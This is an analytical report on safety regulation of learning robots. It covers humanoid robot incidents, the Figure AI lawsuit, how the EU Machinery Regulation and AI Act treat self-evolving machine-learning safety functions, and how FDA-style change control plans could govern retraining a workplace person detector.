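In one of several less serious incidents at public shows, a robot tripped and fell at a school sports day in Xinjiang, China, in May 2026 and kept kicking while the performers around it backed away. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* (2026) attributes this to confusion caused by the number of people present, but cites no investigation. Once a robot is lying on the floor, cutting its power can no longer make it fall, so a Category 0 stop would normally be safe again. A maker could add a separate circuit that cuts the robot's power when it is down.

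The following month, a G1 in a clown wig kicked a boy in the stomach at a tourist attraction, also in Xinjiang. NDTV reports that he was not seriously hurt and that his mother complained about the staff's slow reaction. Nobody has publicly established why the robot kicked him. The kick may have been part of its routine, in which case the mistake was letting a child stand within reach.

In September a robot kicked the remote control out of its engineer's hands during a demonstration in China, according to Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns*. He picked it up and regained control, and no injuries were reported. The developers and the authorities had not announced a cause. An operator standing within the robot's reach can lose a hand-held stop button at the moment they need it.

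None of these reports shows that a learned component failed. The new ISO standard probably wouldn't have applied to any of the three events, because the public was present.

### The Figure AI lawsuit

Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025).

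He alleges that he warned them that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash into a steel refrigerator door, Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. He also alleges that the company "gutted" a safety plan he had shown prospective investors. Figure AI says it dismissed him for poor performance, calls his allegations falsehoods and says it will discredit them in court. As of early October 2026, there appeared to be no public report of a ruling, settlement or trial date, so the claims remain untested.

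## The EU Machinery Regulation and behaviour that changes after sale

A company that sells a humanoid or another industrial robot in the European Union must comply with EU safety law even if no standard exists yet for that kind of robot. From 20 January 2027, the main law will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. In its recitals, which explain the law's purpose but are not binding, the EU mentions machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous, and a 2020 report in which the Commission found gaps in how the old Machinery Directive dealt with such machines.

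For most machines, including ordinary robot arms, the manufacturer assesses its own product, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. For some products, the manufacturer needs a notified body, an independent organisation designated by an EU state to assess products against EU law. Whether a robot with a learned safety function needs one can depend on the meaning of "self-evolving behaviour", which the regulation does not define.

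### Which products need a notified body

Annex I lists the products subject to stricter procedures. Manufacturers must use a notified body for products in Part A. For products in Part B, which include circular saws and devices that detect people, they can do without one if they follow harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement.

Part A has six entries, two of which concern machine learning:

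- Item 5 covers separately sold safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions.
- Item 6 covers machinery with built-in systems of the same kind that nobody has sold separately, but only as regards those systems.

The manufacturer can choose among three procedures. In the first, the notified body examines one example of the design, and the manufacturer then checks that every unit matches it. In the second, the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system. In the third, it examines each machine individually. A certificate for a design lasts at most five years, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). A supplier who retrains a detector every month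 would produce 60 versions in that time.

A robot maker that buys a certified detector doesn't need a new outside assessment of the robot merely because it contains that detector. A learned controller that performs no safety function doesn't need assessment by a notified body either. For example, a palletising arm needs no notified body for its self-tuning controller if its protective stop depends on a conventional scanner. The manufacturer must still meet the safety requirements in Annex III.

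### What Annex III requires of machines that learn

Before selling a machine, the manufacturer must assess its risks. Under Annex III, this assessment must include foreseeable hazards from intended changes in the machine's behaviour after sale. For example, if a palletising arm will learn to move faster, the manufacturer must consider the longer stopping distance before selling it.

Section 1.2.1 covers control systems, and some of its requirements apply to every machine, whether or not it learns. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions during the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including while the machine is learning.

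These rules allow some online learning. For example, a controller may learn to damp small vibrations if nothing it can learn would endanger anyone. But safe Bayesian optimisation with workers nearby would probably not satisfy section 1.2.1, because even a valid safety guarantee may allow an occasional unsafe test.

Control systems with self-evolving behavior that can operate with varying levels of autonomy have three further requirements:

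- They must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- They must allow the recording of data about safety-related decisions made by software, and somebody has to keep the data for a year.
- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it remains safe.

The requirement for a defined movement space would stop the palletising arm from learning a shortcut across the aisle, provided the manufacturer left the aisle out of that space. An ordinary program could enforce this by blocking movements outside a fixed boundary. The task is harder to define for a robot foundation model that accepts spoken instructions. If the manufacturer defines it as "handling objects in a warehouse", the model can do almost anything and still be within that definition.

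The recording requirement leaves open how much detail the manufacturer must keep. A person detector that runs at 20 frames per second makes about 631 million decisions a year. If each record is 100 bytes, a year's records take up 63 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap drive. Keeping the images as well, at 100 kilobytes each, would take 63 terabytes. The short records would show that the detector reported nobody in the cell at 10:42, but an investigator would probably need the image to learn that a worker was kneeling behind a pallet. The Regulation also limits the purpose of these records to proving conformity when a national authority asks, so a supplier that wants to train the detector's next version on them should first check that this is allowed.

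It is also unclear what it means to correct a neural network. An operator can stop the arm at any time, but this does not fix the faulty network. The supplier can go back to an earlier version of a frozen model, but if the model learns online, the supplier would have to save copies regularly and know which of them was still safe.

For every machine, Annex III also requires a log of the safety software versions uploaded after sale, and each entry must remain available for five years. The machine must be able to show which safety-critical software it is running. These requirements would help an investigator establish whether a detector missed someone before or after a software update was installed.

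Section 1.1.6 requires manufacturers of self-evolving machines to adapt them, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions in a way operators understand. For example, if a worker relies on an arm's two-second pause to pick up fallen cartons and the controller learns to shorten that pause, a light that comes on before the arm moves would still warn the worker.

A walking robot may have more trouble with general requirements unrelated to learning. Machinery must be stable enough not to fall over, and a power failure must not lead to a hazardous situation. A humanoid that collapses without power seems to violate both requirements if somebody is standing next to it. Under Annex III, if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet every objective, the manufacturer must come as close as possible. A manufacturer would make a more convincing case by using a fence to keep people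 out of the robot's falling range than by relying on that clause.

### When learning counts as a substantial modification

A substantial modification is a change after sale that makes whoever carries it out responsible for a new conformity assessment. Under Article 3, a change qualifies only if it meets four conditions:

- Somebody changes the machine, physically or digitally, after it has gone on the market or into service.
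- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
- The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- The machine now needs either new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures to keep it stable or strong enough.

If the manufacturer planned for a machine to keep learning after sale, that learning is not a substantial modification, even if it makes the machine more dangerous. The manufacturer must address that danger in the risk assessment before sale. According to the regulation's recitals, this assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees at that point.

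The Regulation doesn't specify how detailed a plan has to be. One manufacturer might write only that the controller will improve with use. Another might write that the controller may change the arm's acceleration between 2 and 3 metres per second squared, and attach stopping distances for both values. Suppose each controller then learns to shorten the pause that the worker relies on. Both manufacturers planned for learning, but neither planned this change. The better view is probably that a manufacturer has foreseen only the changes whose risks it could have assessed, because otherwise one vague sentence in the manual would exempt everything the machine ever learned. (The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has a related rule for changes that a supplier determines in advance.)

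The condition about protective measures can also impose different duties for changes that create the same danger to workers. Suppose a factory retrains a gripping model on its own data without the arm manufacturer's knowledge, and the arm starts lifting two cartons at once, so it needs more room to stop. If the factory has to add a second scanner and connect it to the safety controller, it has made a substantial modification and takes on the manufacturer's duties. If it can solve the problem by enlarging the existing scanner's zone, it has added no guard or protective device, so on a literal reading the modification is not substantial. The factory then doesn't need a new conformity assessment, though it still has duties as an employer under workplace safety law.

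Importers and distributors have a lower threshold for taking on the manufacturer's duties. Under Article 17, they do so if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer who installs a retrained model before delivery could therefore become the manufacturer without meeting all four conditions.

A planned update is not a substantial modification, but if it retrains a certified detector, the supplier would presumably still have to show the notified body that the certificate remains valid. The notified body examined the detector with its original parameters, and retraining changes them.

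### Two readings of "self-evolving behaviour"

The wide reading is that every safety component that uses machine learning has self-evolving behavior, even if its parameters never change after sale. Intertek (2025) describes this reading and concludes that models trained and frozen before installation are covered. In its view, the risk comes from the adaptive nature of machine learning as well as from continued learning. Testing companies such as Intertek would gain business if this reading prevailed.

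The narrow reading is that the phrase covers only components that keep learning after sale. This reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better. A person detector with fixed weights doesn't evolve by itself, and if a retrained version replaces it, the supplier has made the change. Lawmakers could have covered every trained component by writing only "using machine learning approaches", without "self-evolving". Annex III also supports the narrow reading, because it links self-evolving behaviour to hazards that appear during the machine's life.

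The recitals support both readings. Under Recital 54, self-evolving systems belong on the list because of their data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen neural network also depends on its training data and is just as opaque as one that keeps learning, so these reasons favour the wide reading. Recital 55 then excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector arguably meets the first condition, since it can no longer learn, but it doesn't clearly meet the second, because its ability to recognise people came from training rather than programming. The recital therefore doesn't settle whether frozen models are excluded.

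Supporters of the wide reading can also argue that the narrow one would leave items 5 and 6 almost empty. Suppliers don't currently sell safety functions that learn online, and TR 5469 allows safety functions to learn only offline. It would be strange to create two categories for products that hardly exist. But lawmakers sometimes regulate a technology before it reaches the market, and a safety function that changes its own parameters would be a good candidate for early regulation.

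The drafting history doesn't settle whether the final text covers frozen models. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed software ensuring safety functions, "including AI systems", and machinery with such AI systems built in, which would have covered a frozen detector. Parliament and the Council reached an informal agreement in December 2022, according to European Sources Online's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 on machinery*, and the final text has the narrower phrase about self-evolving behavior. The negotiators clearly meant to remove something, but they may have meant to remove only conventional software, which would fit recital 55, or frozen models as well.

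The table applies both readings to four machines from earlier sections.

| Machine | Wide reading | Narrow reading |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen person detector, sold separately | Part A, item 5: notified body compulsory | Part B, as a device that detects people: notified body needed unless harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement |
| Robot arm whose maker has built in its own frozen detector | Part A, item 6: notified body assesses the detector | Not in Annex I: the maker assesses the arm and the detector itself |
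| Palletising arm with a controller that tunes itself online and a conventional scanner that stops it | Controller not in Annex I, but the three extra requirements in section 1.2.1 probably apply | Same result |
| Humanoid whose frozen walking network carries out the protective stop | Part A, item 6: notified body assesses the stopping system | Not in Annex I: the maker assesses the whole robot |

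The dispute currently makes little practical difference for the separately sold detector. No harmonised standard fully covers a learned detector, so its supplier would probably need a notified body even on the narrow reading. The European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026), the draft minutes of an April meeting, supports this by stating that products in Part B may need a notified body if they have digital elements that no suitable standard covers.

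The dispute matters most for built-in systems. Under the narrow reading, a robot maker could avoid an outside assessment by developing the detector itself instead of buying one, even if the network and the danger to workers were the same. This route might especially attract makers with little experience of functional safety.

Batch updates can also be hard to classify. If engineers retrain a detector and decide whether to install it, the detector hasn't changed itself. But a supplier could automate the process, so that the robots send in images every night and receive new parameters every morning without anyone's approval. Each version would stay fixed for a day, but over a year the robot's behavior would change much as it would with online learning. Even on the narrow reading, a notified body could reasonably treat the whole process as self-evolving.

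The narrow reading seems closer to the regulation's words, and the wide reading closer to the reasons the lawmakers gave, so a court could choose either. Until one does, a manufacturer with a frozen safety function takes a larger risk by assuming the narrow reading than the wide one. Assuming the wide reading could mean losing some money and time on an assessment it didn't need. But if it assesses the product itself and a court later adopts the wide reading, every unit it has sold will have gone through the wrong procedure.

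### The notified bodies' recommendations and the unfinished guide

Notified bodies agree on common answers to questions that the law leaves open and publish them as recommendations for use, which they treat as general guidance. Two of these concern items 5 and 6. The notified bodies' committee approved both in June 2025, and the Commission's expert group endorsed them that November.

Under Recommendation 00.513, if a machine has a built-in learned safety system, the notified body assesses only that system, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the rest. This follows the wording of item 6 and keeps the cost down, but the boundary of the system can be hard to draw. For example, a person detector does not protect people if the arm's brakes are weaker than the detector's designers assumed. A humanoid's ability to stop depends on its walking network, balance sensors, computer and leg motors,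 which together make up much of the robot.

Under the AI Act, a body that assesses high-risk AI systems normally needs a separate designation. Recommendation 00.514 allows a notified body for machinery to check learned safety functions against the AI Act's requirements without becoming a full notified body for AI. The body must still meet certain AI Act conditions, including independence from the manufacturer and staff who know about AI. Neither recommendation explains which products have self-evolving behavior.

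The Commission's guide to the Regulation is the most likely place for an answer. The Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting the guide, reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions in its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). The leader of the AI subgroup had written a basic proposal to give the experts a common text to comment on, and planned further meetings in June and July to prepare a final draft. The group also reported slow progress on substantial modification after two meetings.

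Even a finished guide would not settle the dispute. Commission officials told the expert group that it would be purely supportive and non-binding. At the same meeting, during a disagreement about seat belts, member states pointed out that courts would follow the legal text. Courts would also follow the legal text on "self-evolving behaviour". The group planned its next meeting for 22 October 2026, three months before the Regulation applies.

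Certificates issued under the Machinery Directive stay valid until they expire, but they don't cover the new requirements on AI. According to the European Commission, a manufacturer can obtain a supplementary certificate for those requirements alone. The Commission was reviewing about 670 harmonised standards for use under the Regulation and planned to restrict some of them where they don't cover new requirements such as those on AI. A robot maker may therefore be able to rely on ISO 10218 for the arm's guards and brakes, but not for a learned detector.

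### Moving machinery out of the AI Act's main rules

The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and EU product law listed in Annex I of the Act requires a third party to assess that product. The Act's requirements apply directly to products under the laws in Section A of the annex. Almost none of them apply directly to products under the laws in Section B, which include aircraft and cars, and lawmakers have to write equivalent requirements into those laws.

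*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. The European Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and the Council. These acts must apply by 2 August 2028. Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

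The amendment also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now performs a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A person detector clearly qualifies. Under the recitals, systems meant solely for purposes such as automation, convenience or better performance don't qualify, which clearly excludes a model that chooses how to grip a carton.

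However, the new definition, like the old one, also covers a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety. A gripping model that drops a heavy carton on somebody's foot seems to meet this description, even though its purpose is automation. The lawmakers wanted a narrower definition but narrowed only one of its two alternatives, and a manufacturer can't be sure that the recital will prevail over the text. This uncertainty has limited effect for a gripping model as long as the machine needs no third-party assessment.

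The dispute over "self-evolving behaviour", which the Machinery Regulation doesn't define, affects these rules too. On the narrow reading, a robot maker who builds in a frozen detector needs no third-party assessment, so the detector wouldn't be a high-risk AI system and the requirements due in 2028 might never apply to it. On the wide reading, a notified body would have to assess the same detector from January 2027, and the detector would have to meet the new requirements from August 2028.

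### Duplication or a gap

Machine makers argued that applying both laws directly would duplicate work. A company selling a robot with a learned detector would have had to assess its risks, keep records and prepare documentation under each law, and perhaps deal with two notified bodies. Lawmakers accepted that applying both might lead to overlaps and gave this as a reason for the move.

This argument is strongest when it concerns paperwork. Elsewhere in the same amendment, the European Union says the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, because the Act deals with problems specific to AI, such as unpredictable behaviour and poor robustness. The Act also lets companies combine its risk and quality management with what product law already requires. Under recommendation 00.514, one notified body could have done both assessments. Companies would still have had to work out which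 requirements overlapped, and that work is expensive for a small robot maker.

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation sets duties specifically for self-evolving systems. It limits a learning machine's task and movement space, and it requires records of safety-related decisions and that somebody can always correct the machine. Trade unions were therefore wrong to say that the Regulation has no AI-specific duties, which was part of their argument that the move would leave workers with a gap in protection. But they have a stronger point about what the Regulation leaves out, as a comparison with the AI Act shows.

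| Subject | Machinery Regulation from January 2027 | AI Act requirements that the Commission must reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Includes foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution | Continues throughout the system's life |
| Training data | No specific requirement | Data must be relevant and sufficiently representative |
| Accuracy | Errors in control logic must not lead to hazardous situations | Supplier must state accuracy levels and design for robustness |
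| Records | One year for safety decisions, five years for software versions | Automatic logs, normally kept for at least six months |
| Human control | Must be possible to correct a self-evolving machine at all times | People must be able to oversee the system while it is in use |
| After sale | Manufacturer must correct unsafe products and inform authorities of risks | Supplier must also monitor performance under a plan and report serious incidents |

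Of the missing requirements, the one on training data probably matters most for the palletising cell. A supplier who trained a detector only on volunteers walking upright in a bright hall would break no specific rule on data in Annex III. An inspector could still object that the resulting errors lead to hazardous situations, but would have to find the errors first. Under the narrow reading, the three extra requirements in section 1.2.1 wouldn't apply to a frozen detector either.

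Even if machinery had stayed in Section A, the gap would have existed for about 18 months, because the amendment also postponed the AI Act's requirements for other products with high-risk AI to 2 August 2028. Machines sold between January 2027 and that date would have had to meet only the Machinery Regulation's requirements.

The move matters more after August 2028, when the AI Act's requirements will take effect automatically for products still in Section A. Nothing will change for machinery unless the Commission has adopted its delegated act in time, and either Parliament or the Council can block the act by objecting within two months. The amendment requires the Commission to reflect the AI Act's relevant requirements and ensure a consistent level of protection, which leaves it room to adapt them to robots. A careful adaptation could protect workers better than the general text, for instance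 by requiring test data on people who kneel or reach into machines.

### What remains of recommendation 00.514

Recommendation 00.514 took its main rule from Article 43(3) of the AI Act, which allows notified bodies under product law to check AI requirements. That article applies to the laws in Section A, so it stopped applying to machinery after the move to Section B. The AI Act's conditions for notified bodies no longer apply to machinery either. The recommendation was still on the notified bodies' list in May 2026, two months before lawmakers adopted the amendment.

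The recommendation is still correct that a notified body for machinery needs no designation under the AI Act, now for the simpler reason that the AI Act doesn't govern the body's assessments. The rest of the recommendation no longer works, because it entitles the notified body to check a detector against the AI Act's requirements, when the body's task is to check it against Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. Until the delegated act adds to Annex III, a supplier could reasonably refuse to provide evidence that only the AI Act requires.

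Losing the conditions on staff may matter more to workers. The Machinery Regulation has its own rules on notified bodies' competence, but the recommendation had made experience with AI a condition for assessing learned safety functions. An expert in relays and light curtains might accept a detector's 99% accuracy per frame without asking whether the misses cluster. The notified bodies could fix this by rewriting the recommendation to set out the AI expertise they expect, without relying on the AI Act. National authorities could also ask for such expertise when they designate a body for items 5 and 6.

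### Great Britain and the United States

Great Britain still applies its 2008 machinery regulations, which implemented the old EU directive and have no provisions on self-evolving behaviour. The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers accept products that meet EU requirements. Where they use this power for machinery, a manufacturer can sell the same robot in Great Britain and the EU after one assessment, and British workers benefit from EU requirements that their own law lacks. Northern Ireland follows the EU Regulation under its post-Brexit arrangements.

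The United States has no equivalent of items 5 and 6. Its federal workplace safety regulator has no standard specifically for robots and mainly regulates employers, who must protect workers from recognised hazards. For technical detail, companies rely on consensus standards written by committees of manufacturers, users and other experts. The main one for industrial robots is R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218. It is voluntary, but an inspector or a court can use it as evidence of what a careful employer would have done.

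An American supplier can retrain a person detector and install the new version overnight without asking a notified body. This lets the supplier correct a dangerous weakness quickly, but the update can also introduce a new one. Customers and insurers can demand an independent assessment before they accept the update, and a supplier that skips one may have to defend that decision in court if the detector misses someone.

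## Approving changes in advance: the medical-device change plan applied to robots

An American supplier has less freedom to retrain the software in a medical device than to retrain a robot's person detector. If the change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, the supplier normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. Since December 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The supplier can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, provided it follows the plan's methods and meets its targets.

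### What a plan contains

The current guidance for devices with AI is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued that August. It recommends the same three parts as the more widely discussed December edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024):

- The description of modifications lists each intended change and how the device should perform afterwards.
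- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install it, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others.

In the 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA advised manufacturers to include only a few specific changes in a change plan, all of which they can test. They may retrain a model to perform better on the same kind of input, accept input from new sources such as another make of scanner, or adapt the device to a subgroup of its existing patients. The intended use has to stay the same. If an update fails its acceptance criteria because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't install the update.

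One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when an intensive-care patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants fewer false alarms, and its change plan lets it install a retrained version if the share of real emergencies detected stays within a fixed margin of the original's. In one scenario, the new version can also predict instability before it begins. The manufacturer can't claim this ability without a new application, because the plan has no method for testing predictions.

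The FDA also wants manufacturers to compare each new version with both the original device and the previous version. If they compared it only with the previous one, small losses could build up. Five updates that each lost one percentage point would leave the device five points worse than the one the FDA approved.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease. The update was made under an approved plan. The new version had to meet the targets set for the original, on a locked test set that shared no patients with the training data. The developers also had to check that it was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

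### How many devices have one

Few manufacturers use these plans. Patryk Dabek and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis found that 43 (5.4%) of the 794 devices with AI that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one (Eglovitch, 2026, *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*). They call this a possible missed opportunity and suspect there are barriers that nobody has identified. But FDA staff stressed in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) that plans are optional, and the guidance was still a draft for most of the period. The low share is therefore little evidence of how well the plans work.

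Public documents listed the intended changes for 90% of the plans and described the protocol for 83%. Eglovitch doesn't break the changes down by type, so these figures don't show how many plans cover retraining and how many only add a compatible scanner.

The FDA has accepted continuous learning in principle. In the 2024 edition of its guidance, the agency covered software that updates itself automatically and promised to consider plans for such updates, preferably with clear limits on what may change. This is not the same as approving a particular device that learns in use. According to *AEGIS*, a proposal for supervising medical AI after sale, manufacturers generally lock devices once they are on the market, and even a change within an approved plan needs controlled validation. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*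 also warns that a plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning. So far, the FDA's plan is mainly a way to approve what this report calls batch updates.

### The AI Act's rule and machinery

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but that a change doesn't count as substantial if the supplier determined it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. Like the Machinery Regulation, the Act doesn't specify how precisely the supplier has to define these changes.

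This rule has not applied directly to machinery since July 2026, because only a short list of the Act's provisions still does, according to Mondaq's summary of the amendment. The European Commission has to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation, but it may leave this rule out because the rule concerns the assessment procedure and isn't a requirement for the AI system itself.

A planned update is not a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation, but the supplier of a certified detector would still have to satisfy the notified body. The supplier could ask that body to review a change plan at the first assessment, and a good plan would probably make later reviews quicker. The plan would not have the legal effect of an FDA approval.

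### A plan for a person detector

The plan below is an example, and no supplier or assessor has used it. It assumes that a laser scanner alone provides the required protection in the palletising cell and that the detector can only add stops. The supplier in this example has 1,000 such cells in service and wants to retrain the detector as clothing and lighting change.

| Part of the plan | Content |
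|---|---|
| Allowed changes | Retraining on images of new clothing, new lighting and new pallet wrap |
| Excluded changes | Higher arm speeds, new sites, new camera positions, online learning, and letting the detector cancel the scanner's stops |
| Locked test set | 30,000 staged approaches and 500 critical cases, held by a separate team |
| Acceptance rule | No late detection in the 30,000 approaches, and no loss of any critical case that an earlier approved version detected in time |
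| Silent running | Four weeks in 20 cells beside the old version |
| Staged release | One cell for a week, 50 cells for a week, then all 1,000 |
| Monitoring | Staff review every approach where the scanner found a person and the detector did not |
| Rollback | The previous version stays on the cell's computer, and a supervisor can restore it while the arm is stopped |

The plan excludes higher speeds because a detector's test results can't show whether the arm still stops in time. At a new site, the camera may be mounted at a different height and workers may approach from a different direction, so the integrator has to assess the cell again.

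Critical cases are situations where a miss is especially likely or dangerous, such as when a worker is kneeling behind a pallet or lying on the floor. A margin like the one in the FDA's alarm example would be too large for these cases. With a margin of one percentage point, a new version could miss five more of the 500 cases than the old one, and those might be the only five with a worker on the floor.

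The stricter rule will sometimes reject a version that is better on average. This is usually acceptable because the old version can stay in service while the developers try again. If the supplier wanted the update to fix a dangerous weakness in the old version, the arm should run more slowly in the meantime.

Passing all 500 critical cases protects against known weaknesses but is poor evidence of a low error rate. By the rule of three, 500 approaches without a miss support only the claim that the miss rate is below 0.6%, at 95% confidence.

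### Thirty thousand approaches for each version

The other part of the test set supports a claim that the detector misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 approaches. Supporting that claim requires about 30,000 independent approaches without a miss, according to the rule of three.

Even 1 miss in 10,000 approaches is far too many for a safety function that works alone. At ten approaches an hour, that rate means 10⁻³ misses an hour, a thousand times the upper limit for PL d, so the plan relies on the scanner.

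A version that only just meets the claim will almost always fail the test:

| True miss rate | Chance of passing 30,000 approaches |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 97% |

A supplier whose detector is ten times as good as claimed should therefore expect about one update in four to fail by chance.

Collecting the approaches takes time because they have to be independent. If each volunteer can provide ten approaches that differ enough in posture, clothing and lighting to count separately, the supplier needs 3,000 volunteers. At 200 volunteers a week, collection takes 15 weeks, which limits the supplier to three updates a year. If collection starts in early December, when the padded coats appear, it finishes in mid-March.

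The supplier could save time by storing the images and replaying them to each new version, but developers would learn something about the images from every result. In the 2024 edition of its guidance, the FDA asked manufacturers who reuse test data how they will stop developers from learning too much about it.

A larger test set can compensate for reuse if the developers learn only whether each version passed. Each result can lead to one of two next versions, so over ten tests there are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different versions they could produce. To keep the chance that any inadequate one passes below 5%, the supplier needs about 99,000 approaches, a third of what ten fresh sets would require. The calculation no longer holds if the developers learn which images the detector got wrong, which is the information they most want.

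A stored set of images also gets out of date. The plan allows retraining for new clothing, but a set recorded last year doesn't include this year's coats. In addition to replaying the old images, the supplier has to add new tests of people approaching the robot that cover whatever prompted the update.

### From silent running to rollback

During silent running, the new version receives the same camera images as the old one, but the cell records its output without acting on it. Staff then review every approach on which the two versions disagree. If the 20 cells run 16 hours a day with ten approaches an hour, they record about 90,000 approaches in four weeks. These include events that nobody thought to stage, such as a visitor with an umbrella, but they can't replace the locked test because the same few hundred workers walk past every day. The new version should run on its own circuit board,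 since two networks sharing one could slow each other down and delay a stop.

In the staged release, the new version takes control. One cell has about 1,100 approaches in a week, enough to reveal a wrong camera setting or frequent false stops. Fifty cells have 56,000. If the detector misses 1 approach in 10,000, staff should find five or six misses across the fifty cells in that week. If it has become ten times worse, they should find about 56. Staff can count only the misses that the scanner catches, so the true number may be higher.

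Monitoring has to be designed to detect such misses. *AEGIS* makes this point about medicine, where the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in performance because a decline isn't a reportable event. Robot accident records have the same limitation, because a detector could miss more people every month and the records wouldn't show it until somebody was hurt.

Rollback is quick but not always safe, because it can restore a fault that the new version was meant to fix. For example, the old version may miss people in padded coats, which makes it risky to restore in January. The plan should therefore pair rollback with a lower arm speed or a larger scanner zone until the supplier has fixed the new version.

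### Assurance cases that change with the data

A plan fixes the tests in advance, but the assumptions behind them can become false between updates. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, in which engineers connect the safety argument to data from operation and revise it when the data no longer fit. Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of self-driving cars, has argued for safety performance indicators, a related idea. Each indicator ties a measurement to a particular claim and sets a threshold; if the measurement crosses it, the claim may be false.

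Suppose the detector misses kneeling people once in 1,000 approaches and everyone else once in 100,000. If 1% of approaches are by kneeling people, as in the assurance case, the overall miss rate is about 1 in 50,000. Then a new type of carton starts to jam, and kneeling workers rise to 3% of the approaches logged. The overall rate doubles to about 1 in 25,000, although the network has not changed. An indicator that tracks the share of kneeling workers would alert the supplier within weeks, whereas a conventional assurance case might go unread until the next update.

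A month without recorded misses can raise confidence when it shouldn't, as decades of flying did with the Nimrod aircraft. The detector may be working well, or the scanner may have missed the same people the detector did. A sensible safeguard would be to withdraw claims automatically based on operating data, but require a person to approve any stronger claim.

### Whether the plan suits robots

The FDA's approach works best when one manufacturer controls the device and its installations are alike, though it also allows updates that differ between hospitals if the plan states which local conditions justify them. Responsibility for a robot cell is more divided. The supplier knows the network, the integrator knows the stopping distances, and the factory knows that its workers have started wearing padded coats. A plan has to name who reviews the disagreements and who can stop a release, or each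 party may assume another is doing it.

Testing every site fully is also impractical. If 200 sites each needed 30,000 approaches, the supplier would have to stage six million for every update. It could instead run the full test once and have each integrator stage 100 approaches after installation. Zero misses in 100 approaches would support only the claim that the miss rate is below 3%, which is enough to find a badly aimed camera but not a rare network error.

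A more serious difference is how quickly a robot can injure someone. Fibresolve informs a doctor's diagnosis, and the intensive-care software calls staff to a patient. An error in either could be fatal, but someone often has time to question the output. A worker and an arm approaching each other at 2.6 metres per second cover the 1.19-metre separation distance in less than half a second. Monitoring and rollback can prevent later injuries, but they come too late to prevent the first.

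For the same reason, robot makers should be wary of an idea the FDA raised in August 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* reports that the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale for devices with generative AI and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This may be reasonable for software that summarises a patient's records. But if a detector is the only thing that stops a robot arm, the missing evidence would have to be collected while people work within the arm's reach.

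Surgical robots may be the first machines to test such plans close to people. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper from the American surgeons' society SAGES, recommends them for digital surgery, including for systems that learn continuously. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that the FDA published draft guidance on applications for robot-assisted surgical devices in September 2026 and hopes to finalise it within a year. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also issued guidance on change plans for software of all kinds. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the regulators think the concept could apply to other medical technology but have announced no guidance for it.

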